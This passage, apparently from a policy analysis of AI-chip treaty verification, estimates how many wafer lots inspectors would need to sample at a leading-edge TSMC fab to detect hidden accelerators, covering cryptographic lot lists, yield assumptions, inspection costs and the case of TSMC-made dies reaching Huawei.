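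The hardest objection is probably customer secrecy, because a full lot list shows how much each customer is ordering and when its next product will be ready. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes a method for nuclear sites that would help here. The host commits to each site's entry separately and reveals entries one at a time as inspections proceed, without exposing the others. Each entry contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves the host wrote the entry after receiving the number.

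In a fab, the operator could hand over 3,600 separate hashes and reveal only the entries that the draw selected. Karamuk and colleagues report that a commitment takes about 67 bytes per item, so even a list of all 90,000 wafers would need about six megabytes. If inspectors sample older-process wafers less heavily, each entry's group would have to stay visible, because they need to know it before they draw.

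Hidden entries also create a new way to cheat. An operator could list its correctly labelled lots twice, which would make each mislabelled lot about half as likely to be drawn, and the inspectors couldn't see the repetition. To detect this, they would have to count the boxes in the building and compare the total with the number of entries. A verifiable draw also doesn't show that the list is complete, as Karamuk and colleagues state of their own protocol, so inspectors would still need to check boxes on the floor against the list.

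Opening an entry reveals the product's name, but examining the wafer can reveal its design. The IAEA's rules on managed access let a state request arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, provided inspectors can still do what they need to give credible assurance. A fab version might let inspectors compare a die with its reference in a room from which no images can be taken. The operator could also keep a second die from the same wafer under joint seal, as its own evidence in case the inspectors reported a mismatch.

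## A worked estimate for a leading-edge fab

The example fab in the earlier calculations starts 1,000 wafers a day and gets 42 accelerators from each. Leading-edge production in 2026 is several times that volume, and the newest accelerators use two large dies each, so a wafer yields fewer accelerators. We can put current figures into the same formulas to estimate how many lots inspectors would have to sample at a real site and what that would cost. Most of the inputs are outsiders' estimates, because chipmakers don't normally publish output by fab or yield by product.

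### Wafers, lots and working dies

TSMC's 3-nanometre process is a good test case because Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use it. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources in the Taiwanese press, reports that TSMC started nearly 150,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives 160,000 to 175,000 a month for the second quarter.

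*AI Chip Components*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reaches a similar figure by a separate method. It divides TSMC's reported revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, which gives about 400,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month. I use 150,000 a month here, as the middle of the range.

 A rise to 180,000 would lengthen the list by a fifth without changing the method.

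All of these are totals for a process, which TSMC spreads over several buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes Fab 18 in Tainan, the main site, as eight "phases", each roughly a fab in its own right, with four for the 3-nanometre process and four for the 5-nanometre one. A single leading-edge fab is much smaller. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's newest, Fab 52, at around 40,000 wafers a month, and the newsletter Global Semi Research expects one new 3-nanometre phase to reach 25,000. But TSMC runs its large sites on shared recipes and tool settings, which should make it easier to move production between buildings. Inspectors would therefore do better to put the whole process on one declared list:

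150,000 wafers a month × 12 = 1,800,000 wafers a year

1,800,000 / 25 = 72,000 lots a year

The next step is the number of dies on a wafer. A common approximation divides the usable area of the wafer by the area S of one die, then subtracts the partial dies around the edge:

dies = πr²/S − 2πr/√(2S)

Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimetres are unusable, so the radius r is 147 millimetres. For a die of 800 square millimetres, the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 die positions. This may be slightly low, since Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* counts roughly 72 positions for a die of 762 square millimetres, where the formula gives 65.

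Yield is the least certain input. For Nvidia's B200, an accelerator on a 5-nanometre-class process, Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of dies work, with 60% most likely. Its later figures for advanced processes in general range from 50% to 85%. At 60%, a wafer has 37 working dies. Each B200 uses two dies, and Glenn K. Lockwood, who collects notes on Nvidia hardware, quotes a report that Rubin also uses two. A wafer therefore supplies enough dies for 18.5 accelerators.

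| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started per month | 150,000 | TrendForce, from press reports |
| Wafers per lot | 25 | Normal box size |
| Dies per wafer | 62 | Calculated for an 800 mm² die |
| Share of dies that work | 60% | Epoch AI's central assumption for the B200, applied here to 3 nm |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | B200 and Rubin designs |
| Loss in packaging | None | Simplification |

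The last row is conservative for inspectors. Epoch AI assumes that 5% to 35% of B200 packages fail. An operator with such losses would have to hide more wafers to get the same number of accelerators, which would make the hidden wafers easier to find.

### Three hidden quantities

Suppose an operator wants 100,000 undeclared accelerators in a year. It needs 100,000/18.5, or 5,406 wafers, which fill 217 lots. The usual sample-size formula then gives

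72,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/217)) = 987.1

so inspectors would take one wafer from each of 988 lots for a 95% chance of detection. The table repeats the calculation for ten times more and ten times fewer accelerators.

| Hidden accelerators | Wafers | Lots | Sample for 50% detection | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 541 | 22 | 2,234 | 7,155 | 9,166 |
| 100,000 | 5,406 | 217 | 230 | 760 | 988 |
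| 1,000,000 | 54,055 | 2,163 | 24 | 77 | 100 |

For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would sample 12.7% of all lots to find 10,000 accelerators, 1.4% to find 100,000, and 0.14% to find a million. The 5,000 accelerators used in earlier examples would take 271 wafers here, or 11 lots, and inspectors would have to sample 24% of all lots to find them. Accepting a 50% chance of detection would cut each sample by about three-quarters.

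These sample sizes apply if the operator packs its wafers into full lots. If it instead put one wafer in each of 541 lots, the 9,166-lot sample would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of those wafers. Inspectors would have to spread their sampling over time, because wafers leave the building within about three months. Taking a 988-lot sample over a year would mean drawing 83 lots a month.

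The hidden quantities are small compared with TSMC's output. At about 4,900 wafers a day, 10,000 accelerators take less than three hours of production, 100,000 take just over a day, and a million take 11 days. Outside estimates of capacity would be too imprecise to reveal any of them. TrendForce's and TechNode's figures for the first half of 2026 differ by at least 10,000 wafers a month, while hiding a million accelerators over a year would take only about 4,500 wafers a month.

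Declared accelerators are a poor guide to where inspectors should look, since Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. It thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. Sampling all wafers at the same rate would therefore take more from Apple than from any company whose products the agreement is about. Apple would have reason to object, but if inspectors skipped its lots, the operator would know it could hide undeclared accelerators there.

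Accelerators could also be hidden outside 3-nanometre production. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably runs at only two or three plants. Epoch AI's estimate of 576,000 wafers on that process in the last quarter of 2025 implies about 92,000 lots a year. Sampling those at the same 1.4% would add 1,264 lots a year.

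Sampling everything TSMC makes at that rate would be wasteful. TSMC says its annual capacity exceeded 17 million wafers in 2025 (counting smaller wafers by area), or about 680,000 lots, and 1.4% of those is about 9,300. Most of that capacity is on older processes, which inspectors could sample more lightly if they had a way to check that the wafers belonged on those processes.

### What changes the answer

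The next table changes one input at a time. Every row is for 95% detection on the 72,000-lot list, and the goal is 100,000 accelerators except in the last row.

| Change | Lots the operator must hide | Lots to sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 988 |
| 40% of dies work | 320 | 671 |
| 85% of dies work | 151 | 1,415 |
| 20% of accelerators fail in packaging | 271 | 792 |
| 50 accelerators per wafer | 80 | 2,647 |
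| Test misses one mislabelled wafer in five | 217 | 1,234 |
| Test misses half of them | 217 | 1,975 |
| Goal of 100,000 H100-equivalents | 87 | 2,438 |

Low yield helps inspectors, because the operator has to hide more wafers to get the same number of chips. Inspectors who assume too low a yield will therefore sample too few lots. If they planned for 60% and the fab actually achieved 85%, sampling 988 lots would give an 88% chance of detection instead of 95%. A cautious plan would use the highest credible yield, which would require sampling about 430 more lots a year.

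The row with 50 accelerators per wafer is for a design that needs only one moderate-sized die per accelerator. An operator planning to cheat might well choose such a design, because it could hide 100,000 accelerators in 80 lots. Each would be less powerful than a B200, which is an argument for setting the goal in computing power rather than in number of accelerators.

One common unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines it by 8-bit operations per second, of which Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion. If a current two-die accelerator equals 2.5 H100s, a goal of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 40,000 accelerators, and the sample rises from 988 lots to 2,438.

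Some possible thresholds come from American export policy. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 allotted most countries around 50,000 H100-equivalents each and exempted small shipments of up to about 1,700, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Hiding 50,000 would take 44 lots, and inspectors would have to sample 4,739 lots, or 6.6% of the list. Hiding 1,700 would take 37 wafers, which fit in two lots, and inspectors would have to sample more than three-quarters of the year's output.

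Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and its guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. If each hidden accelerator equals 2.5 H100s, as assumed above, a million of them would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than half of that 4 million. Ten thousand would be 25,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.1% of the world total but five times the 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart call a modest cluster.

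A goal set in computing power also requires more sampling as chips improve. If the next generation does twice as much work per wafer, the operator needs half as many lots to hide the same amount of computing power, and inspectors need roughly twice the sample. A goal set in number of chips keeps the sample size the same but allows twice as much hidden computing power.

### Wafers, laboratories and staff

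The table assumes that inspectors destroy the wafers they sample, which adds $20,000 per wafer to the cost at Epoch AI's median price for a 3-nanometre wafer. Inspectors examine one die from each wafer, with either a quick image at $5,000 or a full analysis at $50,000, the vendor's starting prices quoted earlier. As in the earlier two-test plan, about a tenth of the wafers get the full analysis, which is enough to catch an operator who adds 10% more computing circuits to an approved accelerator.

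| Yearly cost at 95% detection | 10,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden | 1,000,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers taken | 9,166 | 988 | 100 |
| Share of output | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| Value of those wafers | $183 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Quick images only | 8,178 | 888 | 90 |
| Full analyses | 988 | 100 | 10 |
| Laboratory fees | $90 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Laboratory staff | 119 | 12 | 1 |

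The staff figures are guesses, based on half a day of work for a quick image, 20 days for a full analysis, and 200 working days a year per person. They don't include inspectors on site. A post staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five and a half people, so one post in each of Fab 18's four 3-nanometre phases would need 22 people. For the two larger hidden quantities, guarding the seals and watching the exits would take more people than analysing the sample.

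At $20,000 a wafer, a year's 3-nanometre output is worth about $36 billion. Wafers and laboratory fees together would cost 0.08% of that in the middle column and 0.8% in the first. The fee estimate could be much too low, since nobody has priced this work at volume. TechInsights' *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) shows that a commercial laboratory can examine a B200 die with electron microscopes. That report covers the die's structure and materials, but a full analysis for a treaty would also have to recover the circuit.

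The cost of lost wafers is easier to avoid. If inspectors only want to know which product a wafer carries, they could take one rejected die from it after sawing, as for the archive described earlier, and let the other dies go to the customer.

Auditing memory purchases would give a partial check while using up almost no chips. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, which Epoch AI prices at about $15 a gigabyte, or $2,880 per accelerator. A million hidden accelerators would need $2.9 billion worth of HBM, about 8% of the 2025 world market, which Epoch AI puts at $35 billion. An auditor with access to the memory makers' sales records would have a good chance of noticing that. Ten thousand accelerators would need $29 million worth, or 0.08% of the market, which could easily pass as an ordinary discrepancy.

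### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

In the best-known case of accelerators leaving a fab under false pretences, the customer was accused of the cheating. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If each chip was one die and each wafer yielded 50 good dies, that is 40,000 wafers, or 1,600 lots. At 37 good dies per wafer, it is about 54,000 wafers.

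In an earlier account, from October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had secured "thousands" of leading-edge wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, which they called a low volume compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei in China. Even 10,000 wafers would hold only about 500,000 good dies, a quarter of the CSIS figure. The CSIS figure is more specific, but CSIS presents it as an allegation, so the true total could be several times lower.

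On either account, random sampling would have selected some of the wafers. Suppose TSMC had made all 1,600 lots in one year, and the list for that year had 72,000 lots. A sample of 988 lots would have contained about 22 of the 1,600. If there had been 5,000 wafers, or 200 lots, the sample would have contained two or three of those lots.

Inspectors would then have compared each die with the design on record and found that they matched, because TSMC had made the requested design for the customer named on the order. The false statement was about who would end up with the chips, which cannot be determined from a die. A plan designed to find mislabelled wafers would have had no chance of detecting this, even if inspectors had examined every lot in the fab.

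If the agreement had required the fab to state whether each product was an AI accelerator, and the fab had repeated a customer's false claim that this one was not, the first sampled die would probably have exposed the falsehood. According to CSIS's paper on the due diligence rule, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, fabs faced substantial challenges in detecting customers who misrepresented a chip's performance. Treaty inspectors would be better placed to do so, because they could examine the die under a microscope and demand the design file.

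If the fab had correctly declared the wafers as accelerators, only checks on the customer would have helped. The American rule moved toward such checks by requiring approved designers or packaging companies to vouch for chips made on 16-nanometre and more advanced processes. It also barred designers headquartered in China from that role. On paper this closes the route Patel and colleagues describe, but a front company outside China might still pass the vetting. CSIS also doubts the Bureau of Industry and Security has the capacity to enforce the rule.

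Inspectors could also track the chips after they leave the fab. Article VI of the draft treaty proposes monitoring that would require each accelerator to arrive at a declared packaging plant and then at a declared data centre. Under this monitoring, someone buying for Huawei would have had to account for up to 2 million chips that never arrived. The fab sample would still help by confirming how many accelerators had left the fab, and therefore how many the buyer had to account for.
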